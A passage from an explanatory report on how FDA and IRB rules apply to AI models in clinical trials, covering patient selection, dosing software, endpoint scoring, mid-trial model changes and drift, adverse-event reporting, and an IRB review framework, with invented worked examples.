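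The IRB reviews the whole trial in one protocol, in which the algorithm may take up only a few paragraphs.

### Choosing patients for a cancer drug

Suppose a cancer drug works mainly against tumours with a certain mutation, and a pathology model predicts the mutation from images of tumour tissue. If the trial succeeds, doctors may need the model to decide who should get the drug. A test that doctors need in order to use a drug safely and effectively is called a *companion diagnostic*.

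In an invented example, the sponsor screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the mutation. The model selects 170 of them and 80 patients without it. The drug shrinks tumours in half of the patients with the mutation and a tenth of the others, so 93 of the 250 participants respond. The response rate is 37 per cent, whereas a perfect test would have produced a rate of 50 per cent. The model's errors make the drug look weaker, exclude 30 patients who might benefit from it, and expose 80 patients to a drug that probably won't help them.

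The harm to those 80 patients depends on what other treatment they give up. If the trial enrolls only people for whom every standard treatment has failed, they mostly risk side effects. If they postpone a treatment that usually works, the error could be fatal, and the same model would pose a significant risk. The exemption for diagnostic devices will rarely apply unless an established test confirms the model's results before they affect treatment.

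Under the traditional process described by RAPS, the sponsor of such a trial submits an IND to the drug centre and asks the device centre for a risk determination on the model. FDA's *Investigational In Vitro Diagnostics in Oncology Trials* (2019) offers a streamlined process in which sponsors submit everything in the IND. A pathology model probably qualifies as an in vitro diagnostic because it examines tissue taken from the body.

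To use the streamlined process, the sponsor marks the IND form and explains in the protocol how the trial will use the test results, how common the biomarker is, and what tissue the test needs. The drug or biologics centre consults the device experts during its 30-day review of the IND. It then tells the sponsor in its "Study May Proceed" letter whether the test is exempt, nonsignificant risk or significant risk. If the risk is significant, the sponsor must get an IDE approved before starting the trial.

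The process is optional and fairly narrow:

- It covers only cancer drugs that a sponsor is developing together with a diagnostic.
- It covers only new INDs, so a sponsor cannot use it to add a model to an existing drug programme or to change how a trial uses one.
- It excludes trials in which patients need a risky biopsy just to take the test.

The second limit probably excludes many AI models, because a company may not think of using one until after the drug's first trials. A sponsor in that position still has to ask the device centre separately for a determination. A model already in use at a laboratory may also need one. *FDA Issues Guidance Regarding Obtaining Risk Determinations for Investigational IVDs* (Mullen, 2018) described the agency's 2017 draft definition of an investigational diagnostic in drug trials as "expansive".

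By signing the IND form, the sponsor assures the FDA that an IRB will review the complete protocol, including how the trial uses the test. The FDA recommends that the consent form explain what could happen if the test gives a wrong result during screening. But the agency generally does not require the protocol to include detailed information about the test's performance, so an IRB that wants the model's error rates may have to ask for them. In the example above, an IRB with those figures could require the consent form to say that about one in three people the model selects will not have the mutation.

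### Adjusting doses

A model that sets doses can hurt participants more directly. Suppose software reads each participant's weekly blood tests and recommends the next dose of an experimental chemotherapy drug. Too high a dose could destroy the participant's bone marrow, and too low a dose could let the cancer grow.

The drug centre again reviews the IND, but the streamlined process is designed for diagnostics and probably would not cover the software. The sponsor would have to ask the device centre whether the software needs an IDE. It may well need one, because software intended to guide treatment is a device unless an exclusion applies, and a specific dose is an instruction rather than a list of options. The FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives the only clinically appropriate answer is unlikely to help, since nobody yet knows the right dose of an experimental drug.

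The sponsor could object that drug protocols have always contained dosing rules, such as halving the dose if a blood count falls below a certain level, and that nobody asks for an IDE for a rule on paper. The objection is reasonable if the software only applies a rule that the protocol states in full, because the drug reviewers and the IRB can both read the rule. It is much weaker for a trained model whose reasoning nobody can write down. The FDA does not appear to have published guidance that distinguishes between these cases. It has finalised guidance on apps for use with prescription drugs, such as dose reminders, but according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*, that guidance is about how sponsors develop, distribute and label the apps.

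Some models set a dose for a group instead of a person. In many first-in-human trials, researchers give a few participants a low dose, check for harm, and give the next few a higher one. A model that recommends the next step to a committee works more like a statistical method than a treatment device, so the drug reviewers can probably assess it as part of the trial's design. The FDA has separate meeting programmes for sponsors to discuss model-based dosing or unusual trial designs in advance.

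For either kind of model, the IRB should check that the protocol states the range of permitted doses, the largest permitted increase, and who can overrule the software. Dose limits prevent the worst errors but not all errors. A range of 10 to 40 milligrams should keep a patient from getting 400, but a patient who can tolerate only 10 might still get 40.

If a model chose every dose in a successful trial, the results may not hold when doctors choose doses without it. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute has asked the FDA how a drug's label should deal with AI tools used in its trials, according to RAPS.

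### Scoring the trial's result

An *endpoint* is an outcome that researchers measure to judge whether a drug works, such as the amount of scarring in a liver biopsy. A model that scores biopsies after treatment has ended cannot change anyone's care. The sponsor is using the software to measure the drug's effect, not testing whether the software is safe or effective, so an IDE question may not arise. The question can arise if the score influences treatment. For example, participants in a cancer trial may have to stop taking the drug when scans show that their tumours have grown. If a model is used to assess the scans, an error could cause a participant to lose an effective drug.

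The drug centre has the greater interest in an endpoint model because the model's errors can mislead the centre about the drug. Suppose 40 per cent of participants improve on the drug and 20 per cent on a placebo. If the model detects 80 per cent of real improvements and wrongly classifies 10 per cent of everyone else as improved, the measured improvement rates will be 38 per cent on the drug and 24 per cent on the placebo. The drug's apparent advantage will then be 14 percentage points instead of 20.

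Errors that differ between the drug and placebo groups are worse. Suppose the drug does nothing for the disease, and 20 per cent of each group improves. The model detects 80 per cent of the real improvements in both groups. But the drug changes the look of the tissue, so the model wrongly reports improvement in 20 per cent of the treated patients who did not improve, compared with 10 per cent on the placebo. Overall, the model will report improvement in 32 per cent of patients on the drug and 24 per cent on the placebo. Hiding which patients took the drug would not fix this, because the drug itself altered the images. The sponsor needs to test the model on tissue from treated patients.

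A developer can ask the FDA to *qualify* an endpoint tool, which means accepting it for a stated use in drug development. Each new sponsor then doesn't have to justify the tool from the beginning. AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease, has gone through this process. IntuitionLabs notes that pathologists remain responsible for the final reading.

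The protocol may mention the model only in its section on outcomes or statistics, where the IRB could easily overlook it. The board has reason to ask about the model, because if the trial measures the drug's effect badly, participants will have taken the drug's risks for little. The board should also ask whether the software company will receive identifiable images.

### How the FDA judges a model's credibility

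FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way to decide whether the agency can rely on an AI model's output when judging a drug. It defines *credibility* as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use, so a model can be credible for ranking biopsies but not for choosing doses.

The framework has seven steps, and the agency illustrates the first three with a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in the hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but in a new trial the sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home instead. The entries below for steps 4 to 7 extend that example.

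| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which participants can go home after a dose? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model alone decides, using laboratory values and characteristics measured at the start |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Test the model on participants from a different trial |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Count the reactions among people the model called low-risk |
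| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report that some laboratory values were missing |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use | Keep everyone in hospital if the evidence is too weak |

Model risk in step 3 has two components. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome of a wrong answer could be, taking its probability into account. Both are high in the example, because no other evidence affects the decision and a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment.

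The FDA contrasts this with a model that checks whether drug vials contain the right volume. The consequence of a wrong answer is high because it could lead to medication errors, but the model's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. The overall risk is therefore medium. A trial sponsor could lower a model's influence in the same way, for instance by having a doctor examine each participant before they go home. This helps only if the doctor can detect something the model missed.

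The FDA wants more information when the risk is higher. For a high-risk model, it may ask for the full history of the training data, the model's design and the test results. Performance figures should include confidence intervals. For example, if earlier trials included 200 participants whom the model would have classified as low-risk, and none had the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or six reactions at home among 400 participants. If people work with the model, the FDA wants tests of the human and the AI together.

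If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the proposed use.

The framework excludes AI used for drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, such as software that allocates staff or drafts regulatory documents, provided that it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A recruitment program that schedules screening visits is probably outside the framework, but one that selects which patients to invite could be covered because it may change which population the results represent.

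The FDA also declined to address two matters that a trial sponsor needs to settle: how to determine whether a model is a device, and the protection of human subjects. It therefore did not say whether the model in its hospital-monitoring example would need an IDE. It did remind sponsors that the rules on INDs, consent and IRBs still apply. The sponsor agrees with the FDA on whether to submit the credibility report or keep it for inspection, and the agency does not suggest giving it to the IRB. A board reviewing a high-risk model should ask for the report, since it would answer many of the board's questions about accuracy.

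RAPS reported that one organisation, in its comments on the draft, objected that the examples showed risks to patients rather than to the evidence behind a regulatory decision. The criticism seems fair, because a model that measures an endpoint could lead the FDA to approve an ineffective drug without endangering any trial participant, and the agency did not work through such a case.

The framework appears to remain a draft. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from FDA's drug centre, still called it a draft in June 2026, and Drug Discovery News listed it as "still pending finalization". The drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so sponsors have used AI for years without final guidance. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten shared principles for AI in drug development. *CDER plans new guidance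 on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drug centre also plans guidance on checking the software of AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

Staff departures have made the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that by July 2026 the FDA had lost its commissioner (Marty Makary), chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as the drug centre's contact for the draft framework, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

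### The proposed pilot for early-phase trials

On 29 April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot to test whether AI can speed up early drug trials and improve decisions in them. FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) lists possible uses, including recruiting patients, choosing doses, monitoring safety and validating endpoints. The agency also hopes for better "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether a first trial in humans may proceed. It says it will apply the considerations in its draft credibility framework.

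The pilot would recruit sponsors with applications at the drug centre, the biologics centre or the Oncology Center of Excellence, which coordinates the FDA's work on cancer. The device centre is not on that list, although some models that select patients or set doses are likely to be devices. Unless the FDA includes the device centre, a sponsor could get quick advice on its drug and its model's credibility but still have to ask the device centre separately about an IDE.

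In much of the notice, the FDA asked how to choose participants, how to compare AI-supported decisions with traditional ones, and how to measure AI's effect on harm to patients. According to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, industry and academic groups used their comments on the notice to ask the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives and plans, set specific metrics and goals, and consider aligning its approach with other regulators. The drug industry group PhRMA asked how the pilot would relate to the FDA's work on real-time trials. RAPS reported that in those trials, AstraZeneca and Amgen would send the agency results as they occurred. PhRMA also did not want the pilot to delay ordinary meetings with the FDA.

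In its comment on the pilot, ACRO (2026), which represents the companies that run trials for drug makers, asked that its members be allowed to join directly and not just as a sponsor's subcontractors. The Milken Institute, a think tank, wanted patient advocates and community investigators on the pilot's governing bodies. Comments closed on 29 June. The notice created no new legal requirements, as McGuireWoods points out.

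The FDA does not mention IRBs in the notice. It asks what part patient groups and investigators should play in governing the AI, but not how IRBs should review it. The existing rules therefore apply. An IRB must still approve each trial and can refuse one that the FDA has accepted into the pilot.

This omission could slow the pilot down. Even if the FDA reviewed safety data as they arrived and agreed to a new dose within days, the sponsor would still need IRB approval before changing the protocol, unless the change removed an immediate hazard. The sponsor could avoid some of these delays by putting the rules for changing doses in the original protocol, so that the board approves them once. But the board can do that only if the sponsor can specify in advance what the model may change.

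## Changes to the model and harms discovered during a trial

An AI system can change after a trial starts because its developers retrain it, a hospital adjusts a setting, or another company updates a component. It can also start making more mistakes without changing. FDA and IRB rules cover changes and harms during a trial, but most help only if someone notices the problem.

### What the FDA has to approve

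In a trial with an FDA-approved IDE, the sponsor normally needs the agency's approval before changing the investigational plan, which covers both the device and the protocol. The table shows this rule and the three exceptions in eCFR's *Supplemental applications*.

| Route | Which changes | When the FDA hears |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Anything that fits no exception | Before the change |
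| Five-day notice | Device changes that respond to information from the trial and do not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation; protocol changes that do not affect the data's validity, the study's soundness, the balance of risk and benefit, or participants' rights and safety | Within five working days after the change |
| Annual report | Minor changes to the study's purpose, risk analysis, monitoring, labelling, consent materials or IRB details | In the next yearly report |
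| Emergency | Departures from the plan to protect a participant's life or physical well-being | Within five working days after the sponsor learns of it |

To use the five-day notice, a sponsor needs "credible information" that the change qualifies, such as test results or data from the trial. FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) recommends starting with a risk analysis. If the change creates a new type of risk, the sponsor needs approval first. If it doesn't, the sponsor checks whether the device still meets its design requirements, and must finish any testing before making the change. FDA complained that sponsors often sent notices that only promised to test later. FDA normally does not reply to a notice, but it can later tell the sponsor that the change needed prior approval.

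FDA says that software changes can range from minor to significant, but its examples are of physical changes. A sponsor may change the diameter of a catheter without prior approval if tests show that fluid still flows at the intended rate. If the flow no longer meets that rate, the sponsor must adjust the design or apply for approval. For an AI model, sensitivity could take the place of the flow rate, but only if the sponsor set a minimum sensitivity before the trial.

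### What the IRB has to approve

Under 21 CFR 56.108, researchers may not change an approved study without IRB approval unless the change is necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The Common Rule has a matching restriction. IRBs can use expedited review for minor changes, so approval of these need not take long.

The FDA and IRB rules are hard to reconcile for small changes. In 2001 guidance, FDA wrote that sponsors should tell IRBs about changes made under a five-day notice, but that IRBs generally should not need to approve them because the changes presumably do not affect participants' rights or safety. Section 56.108, however, does not exempt such changes from IRB approval. Because only the regulation is binding, a sponsor should get at least expedited approval before making one.

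In a nonsignificant-risk (NSR) study, the IRB's approval is the only check on changes, because the abbreviated rules do not require the sponsor to follow the FDA's rule on changes. A sponsor could retrain its model five times without telling the FDA, as long as the IRB approved each new version. A change can also make the NSR classification wrong, for example if an alert that used to notify a nurse starts ordering antibiotics. The abbreviated rules do not require IRBs to repeat the classification after each change, but an IRB that never does so could approve a study that needs an FDA application.

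### A retrained model, a new threshold, a silent update and drift

The sponsor of the sepsis alert might retrain its model on newer records halfway through an IDE trial. The inputs, outputs and architecture would stay the same, but every learned parameter may change. The regulation does not specify whether that is a significant change in design. FDA's test of whether there is a new type of risk helps only a little. If the new model misses sepsis in fewer patients overall but in more pregnant patients, the sponsor could argue that the risk is still a missed case, but it is safer to treat the added danger to pregnant patients as a new type of risk.

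Whether a sponsor needs FDA approval before using a retrained model also depends on why it retrained the model. A small change may not need prior approval if it responds to information from the trial, such as nurses' reports of too many false alarms. If the sponsor retrained the model because it bought a larger dataset, it needs prior approval even for a small change. The IRB has to approve the new version in either case. When the sponsor applies to market the device, it may also have to justify combining results from the two versions. If it can't, it may have to treat a trial of 300 people as two separate trials of 150.

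The sponsor should seek approval from both FDA and the IRB before changing the alert threshold, even though this alters only a single number. FDA's examples of changes made by five-day notice include a pacemaker that the sponsor began shipping in a different programmed mode, the one investigators used most. An alert threshold is also a setting, but the protocol should specify it, so changing it also changes the protocol and probably affects the balance of risk and benefit that FDA relied on. FDA says that protocol changes that increase safety generally qualify for a notice, but a new threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

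The rules are harder to apply when another company updates a model without telling the sponsor. Suppose the depression chatbot sends participants' messages to a vendor's language model, and the vendor replaces that model without notice. The update did not respond to information from the trial, so it does not qualify for a five-day notice. Formally, it needed prior approval, but the sponsor could not apply for approval of a change it did not know about. eCFR also dates a device change from the day the changed device is distributed to investigators, and in this case nobody distributes anything. An IRB would probably treat the update as an unapproved change to the research.

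The sponsor can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to keep the model fixed during the trial. It can also send the chatbot the same test messages every day, including some about suicide, and look for changes in the replies. These tests may miss small updates, because a language model can give different answers to the same message even when nobody has changed it.

*Drift* is a change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate even though its code stays the same. A hospital laboratory might buy a new analyser, for example, or winter might bring a different mix of patients. Neither the FDA's nor the IRB's rule on changes clearly applies, because nobody has changed the device or the protocol. In an IDE trial, though, the sponsor must promptly inform the FDA and the IRB of significant new information, according to eCFR. The FDA also asks for a supplementary application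 if the sponsor learns something that may adversely affect the risk analysis. The abbreviated rules for NSR studies include neither duty, so the IRB might not hear about drift until the yearly progress report unless the drift causes reportable harm.

All of this depends on someone measuring the model's accuracy during the trial. The principles in FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* include monitoring models after deployment but don't specify a method. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service.

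### Approving changes in advance

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) authorised by the FDA lets the maker of a marketed device carry out planned changes without a new submission. The plan describes the specific changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

FDA gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging in slides on its December 2024 guidance about PCCPs, which it updated in August 2025. The software's PCCP let the maker retrain the model to work faster as long as its accuracy did not fall below a set level. A retrained version that was 20 per cent faster and equally accurate needed no new submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug did, because the plan did not mention that change. In another FDA example, which Healthcare Dive described, the maker of an intensive-care alarm plans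 to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

A PCCP cannot replace the FDA's approval of a change in an IDE trial. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December version, explains that Congress created these plans in 2022 for changes that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA authorises a plan only as part of a marketing authorisation, which an investigational device usually doesn't have. Researchers who study a marketed device should still ask whether it has a PCCP, because the maker could update the device mid-trial with the FDA's permission but without the IRB's.

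*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study it describes did not identify what kept manufacturers from using them.

A sponsor could still write a similar plan into a trial protocol. The obvious place for it is the investigational plan, which must already describe each anticipated change in the device. The table adapts the parts of a PCCP to the sepsis trial, using invented limits.

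| Part of the plan | What the protocol could say |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The sponsor may retrain the model twice and move the threshold within a stated range, but may not add a new use |
| Data and retraining | Which records the developers may train on, and which they must keep separate for testing |
| Performance | A new version may miss no more than four in 20 sepsis cases overall and five in 20 in any listed patient group |
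| Updating | Every ward switches on the same day, the sponsor tells the IRB and investigators beforehand, and the old version stays available |
| Impact | The risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how statisticians will analyse results from different versions |

If the FDA and the IRB both approve such a plan, a change within its limits arguably carries out the approved study instead of altering it, so it should not need further approval. The regulation does not say this, however, and the FDA could reply that "retrain the model twice" is too vague to describe an anticipated change, since nobody knows what the retrained models will be like. The sponsor should therefore ask the FDA to confirm its view in writing and the IRB to state in its approval letter which changes it has approved. The MRCT Center's questions about algorithm stability could help the IRB review the plan.

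Advance approval of planned changes matters most for adaptive models. If a model updated itself every night for 200 nights without that approval, the sponsor might have to test and report 200 separate changes. It is simpler for the sponsor to let the model learn in the background and release a tested, locked version every few months. The sponsor loses some of the benefit of continuous learning but can identify which version each participant used. Developers should also test each release on fresh records, because repeated tests on the same records tend to make a model look better than it is.

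This approach does not work for software that adapts separately to each participant, such as a model that learns how one person responds to insulin. The protocol would have to limit what the software may do, for example by capping each dose, instead of specifying the model.

### Which harms people must report

The device rules require reports of *unanticipated adverse device effects*. These include deaths, life-threatening problems and other serious effects on health associated with a device, if the investigational plan did not identify their "nature, severity, or degree of incidence". They also include any other unanticipated serious problem associated with the device that relates to participants' rights, safety or welfare. According to a draft of FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2021), an effect is generally serious if it is life-threatening, requires hospitalisation, causes disability,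 permanent damage or a birth defect, or requires an intervention to prevent permanent damage.

An investigator who learns of such an effect must report it to the sponsor and the IRB within ten working days, according to the eCFR. The sponsor must evaluate it immediately and send the results to the FDA, all reviewing IRBs and all investigators within ten working days of first receiving notice. If the investigator and sponsor each take the full ten days, the FDA may learn of a death four weeks after the investigator did.

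If the sponsor decides that the effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must stop the trial, or the part that presents the risk, as soon as possible. It must do so within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect. A significant-risk trial cannot restart without approval from both the FDA and an IRB. These duties also apply to NSR studies, and an NSR study that stopped because of an unreasonable risk needs the FDA's approval to resume, so the agency's first decision about such a study may be whether to let it restart.

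These duties do not apply to studies exempt from the IDE rules. Where the IRB rules apply, the board must still have procedures for prompt reporting of unanticipated problems involving risks to participants or others.

Switching off software can also cause harm if staff have come to depend on it. If the sepsis alert has replaced a nurse's regular checks, the protocol should specify who will restart those checks and how quickly.

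The FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025), finalised on 16 December 2025, helped to replace guidance from 2009 and 2012. Its most disputed part concerns drug trials. The University of California quotes the agency as saying that investigators "must submit IND safety reports to the IRB". IND safety reports are a sponsor's warnings about potential serious risks from a drug. NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* now requires investigators to submit all of them.

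The University of California's *UC Comments on FDA Guidance Document* (2026) objected that, under the earlier guidance, investigators sent IRBs only reports of unexpected, research-related problems that suggested a need to change the study or its safeguards, and warned that the extra reports could make it harder for boards to spot important safety problems. The concern seems reasonable, and it is greater for drug trials that use AI, because a board could receive hundreds of reports about the drug but none about an algorithm that chose the wrong patients. A dosing error by an algorithm is easier to catch because the 2021 draft lists a wrong dose as a possible example of a problem that investigators must report to the IRB.

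### Why a missed diagnosis may never become a report

In a device trial, the investigator has to report only unanticipated effects associated with the device, so someone must first suspect that the software contributed to the harm. If a patient dies of sepsis after the software failed to raise an alert, the medical record shows a death from sepsis, and the software's failure can go unnoticed. Drug trials have a broader rule. The investigator must immediately tell the sponsor about almost every serious adverse event, whether or not the drug seems responsible. The main exception is for events that the trial is measuring as outcomes. The sponsor of an AI trial could adopt the drug rule and ask investigators to report every death and every emergency transfer to intensive care.

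Even if the investigator suspects the software, the miss may not count as unanticipated. If the investigational plan predicted that the software would miss four of every 20 sepsis cases, the sponsor expected misses like this one. The phrase "degree of incidence" means that an unexpectedly high rate of misses can count, but an investigator who sees one patient at a time cannot tell whether the rate is higher than predicted.

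A biased pattern of errors can stay hidden for the same reason. Suppose the software misses 40 of 200 sepsis cases, exactly the predicted 20 per cent. It misses 16 of the 40 patients who also have kidney disease (40 per cent), but only 24 of the other 160 (15 per cent). No single miss is surprising. The higher rate among patients with kidney disease could well be reportable, but the reporting rules do not require anyone to calculate it.

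Good logs make the calculation possible. In a significant-risk trial, investigators must record the date and time of each use of the device on each participant, along with the device's batch number or code mark, which for software is probably the version number. In a nonsignificant-risk study, the only records the abbreviated rules require investigators to keep are consent records. An IRB can ask for more, including the threshold, the inputs, the score, and when staff saw an alert.

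Researchers can also audit patients for whom the software raised no alert, but a random sample is a poor way to find a rare disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, four of the 886 without an alert had sepsis. A random audit of 100 of those 886 would have only about a 38 per cent chance of including any of the four. Researchers can find missed cases more efficiently by starting with every patient who turned out to have sepsis and checking whether the software raised an alert in time. Random samples work better for common conditions, and they can reveal cases that doctors also missed.

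A *data and safety monitoring board* is a group of experts who review a trial's results while it is still running. If 12 patients died of sepsis on wards with the alert and 5 died on a similar number of wards without it, no single record would show a problem. Chance could explain the difference, but the board would have reason to investigate. The board should also receive results by model version and patient group, because overall death rates could hide harm to the kidney patients in the example above. The board's agreement can also help a sponsor justify a protocol change, since FDA accepts that agreement as credible information.

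### Example: a threshold change and six missed cases

Suppose a company is testing the sepsis alert at one hospital in a significant-risk trial. Nurses complain about false alarms, so the company wants to raise the alert's threshold. Tests on stored records suggest that false alarms would fall from 98 to 70 per 1,000 patients, but missed cases would rise from four to five in every 20. The example is invented, but its deadlines follow the rules for 2026.

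| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The company asks the FDA and the IRB to approve the higher threshold | Prior approval, because the change affects risk and benefit |
| Wednesday 18 March | The IRB approves, on condition that researchers compare all sepsis diagnoses with the alert log every two weeks | The company must still wait for the FDA |
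| Tuesday 31 March | The FDA approves | The agency has 30 days to review the request |
| Monday 6 April | The hospital starts using the new threshold | |
| Friday 17 April | The first check shows that the software missed six of eight patients with sepsis, one of whom died. The investigator restores the old threshold that evening | The investigator must report the emergency change by 24 April and the harm by 1 May |
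| Monday 20 April | The investigator reports both to the company and the IRB | The company must tell the FDA about the emergency change by 27 April and report its evaluation of the harm by 4 May |
| Tuesday 28 April | The company decides that the risk is unreasonable and turns off the alert. Nurses restart their old checks | The company must stop by 5 May |
| Thursday 30 April | The company sends its evaluation to the FDA, the IRB and the investigator | The trial cannot resume until the FDA and the IRB approve |

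The company had expected the software to miss about two of the eight patients. If the true miss rate were one in four, the chance of missing six or more would be less than 1 per cent. The investigator therefore had good reason to treat the cluster as unanticipated, even though some missed cases were predicted in the plan.

The log shows that the threshold was only part of the cause. On 8 April, the hospital laboratory had installed a new analyser that sent results under a name the software did not recognise. The software treated those results as missing and gave sick patients lower scores. The old threshold would have caught only two of the six missed patients, so restoring it on 17 April did not make the alert safe. Without the log of inputs and scores, the company might have blamed only the threshold and continued the trial.

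Without the IRB's condition, the six cases might have remained separate entries in the hospital's records. If the trial had been an NSR study, the company would have needed only the IRB's approval to raise the threshold, and the FDA might not have known about the trial until it received the company's evaluation on 30 April.

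## Missing guidance and expertise, and what has been built to supply them

In the example of the raised threshold, the IRB found six missed sepsis cases because it had told the researchers to compare every diagnosis with the alert log. No federal guidance for IRBs appears to recommend that check. A board has to think of it on its own, ask someone who knows how models fail, or borrow a checklist from another organisation.

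### Federal guidance for IRBs

As of December 2026, neither OHRP nor the FDA appears to have issued guidance on how an IRB should review machine learning. The closest federal documents are advisory, unfinished, or not written for IRBs.

| Document | Intended readers | Why it leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| SACHRP's two 2022 documents on AI | HHS and IRBs | They bind no one, and HHS has since terminated the committee |
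| FDA's 2025 draft on AI device software | Companies that want to market a device | It is a draft and covers trials only in passing |
| FDA's 2025 draft on AI in drug decisions | Drug sponsors | It is a draft and leaves out the protection of human subjects |
| Good machine learning practice principles | Developers | They are too brief to settle a particular case |
| NIH's page on AI research | NIH's own researchers | NIH does not speak for OHRP or the FDA |

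Speakers at OHRP's 2024 workshop discussed many of the problems, but their opinions are not agency policy.

The usual approval criteria apply to AI trials, but boards have no official answers to practical questions, such as how many test cases are enough or when a retrained model needs a new review. Institutions have therefore developed different answers of their own.

Congress has also not settled whether the Common Rule sufficiently protects people whose identifiable data developers use in secondary research to build AI. The Congressional Research Service listed this as an open question in April 2026. HHS may soon revisit the exemptions that many of these projects rely on. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), compiled in July by an association of public universities, lists a planned HHS proposal on exemptions and IRB oversight. The proposal's title does not show whether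 it would mention AI or whether it would widen or narrow the exemptions.

### Evidence on whether boards can do the job

The federal government inspects few IRBs each year. GAO's 2023 audit found that the FDA had inspected about 130 a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. At the FDA's rate, inspecting all of the roughly 2,300 boards once would take more than 17 years, although some boards do not review FDA-regulated research. GAO recommended that both agencies assess whether they were inspecting enough boards, and that HHS convene experts to work out how to measure a board's effectiveness.

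More inspections would only partly help with AI, because inspectors mainly check whether a board complies with the regulations, for example by keeping proper minutes and having enough members present. A board could pass an inspection even if it had approved a model that nobody had tested on patients like those in the trial.

There is little evidence about IRB reviews of AI studies in particular, and much of it is the judgement of people who work with boards. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) write in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI development, which can leave gaps in risk assessment and delay reviews. Two of the four work at the Mayo Clinic and one at an independent IRB, so they are well placed to know. But their experience cannot show how often boards miss a serious flaw, or whether they miss more flaws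 in AI studies than in drug studies. In the study of 104 protocol reviews described earlier, none of which were about AI, panels often skipped the discussion of risk. The weakness may therefore be partly a general one that has more serious consequences in AI studies.

### The MRCT Center and WCG framework

The framework that the MRCT Center published with WCG in June 2025 is a detailed attempt to fill the gap. The task force behind it had more than two dozen members, from universities, hospitals, IRBs, drug companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A board starts with seven questions:

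1. Is the activity research under the federal definition?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. Is the AI the intervention, or does it help to administer the research?
4. What does the protocol reveal about the algorithm's origins and intended use?
5. Has anyone analysed the algorithm's risks?
6. Does the study qualify for a Common Rule exemption?
7. Does it pose more than minimal risk?

The framework's first two questions use the Common Rule's definitions, and a "no" to either leads to the conclusion that IRB review is "not generally required". That conclusion can be wrong for FDA-regulated studies. A company testing a diagnostic model at one hospital, without aiming to produce generalizable knowledge, would stop at question 1 even if the test was a clinical investigation under FDA rules. The team validating lung-cancer software on 10,000 scans without patient names would stop at question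 2, although it may need IRB approval if the results go to the FDA. The framework's FDA considerations come later, so a board that stops at either question will not reach them. It would be safer to ask first whether the study tests a device.

The framework also calls for boards to consider whether a trial needs an IDE, but it does not explain how to distinguish a significant-risk device study from a nonsignificant-risk one. The omission is odd because IRBs make this decision on the FDA's behalf. Questions 5 and 7 concern minimal risk, which is a different test.

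After the seven questions, the board works out which of three stages the AI has reached. In *discovery*, developers gather data and build early versions. In *translation*, they validate the model and look for risks. In *deployment*, researchers use the tested model in a study where it could affect participants' care. The table applies the stages to the sepsis alert. Its right-hand column is an illustration and not part of the framework.

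| Stage | What the framework tells boards to check | What that means for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Where the data came from, on what terms, and whether anyone could link them to a person | Which hospitals supplied the records, and whether the developers combined them with other datasets |
| Translation | Whether the intended use is clear, and how researchers will measure errors and bias | Whether the alert adds to nurses' checks or replaces them, and how many cases it misses in each patient group |
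| Deployment | Who reviews the output, whether the model can change, and what would trigger another review | Which nurse responds and how soon, which version is running, and how many missed cases would pause the trial |

The last row probably contains the most useful advice. The framework recommends that boards agree in advance with the sponsor or investigator on what would prompt a new review, or a return to a version that performed acceptably. In the raised-threshold example, a rule to pause the trial after three missed cases might have stopped it before the sixth. The framework leaves the number to the board.

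For data, the framework suggests asking whether records are *linkable*, meaning that someone could connect them to a person, as well as whether they are legally identifiable. This helps with a dataset that has no names but includes age, workplace and wearable-device readings, which federal law may treat as de-identified even if a determined person could identify the people in it.

If the AI is the intervention, the board then considers six ethical topics, which together contain 28 numbered questions. In shortened form, they include:

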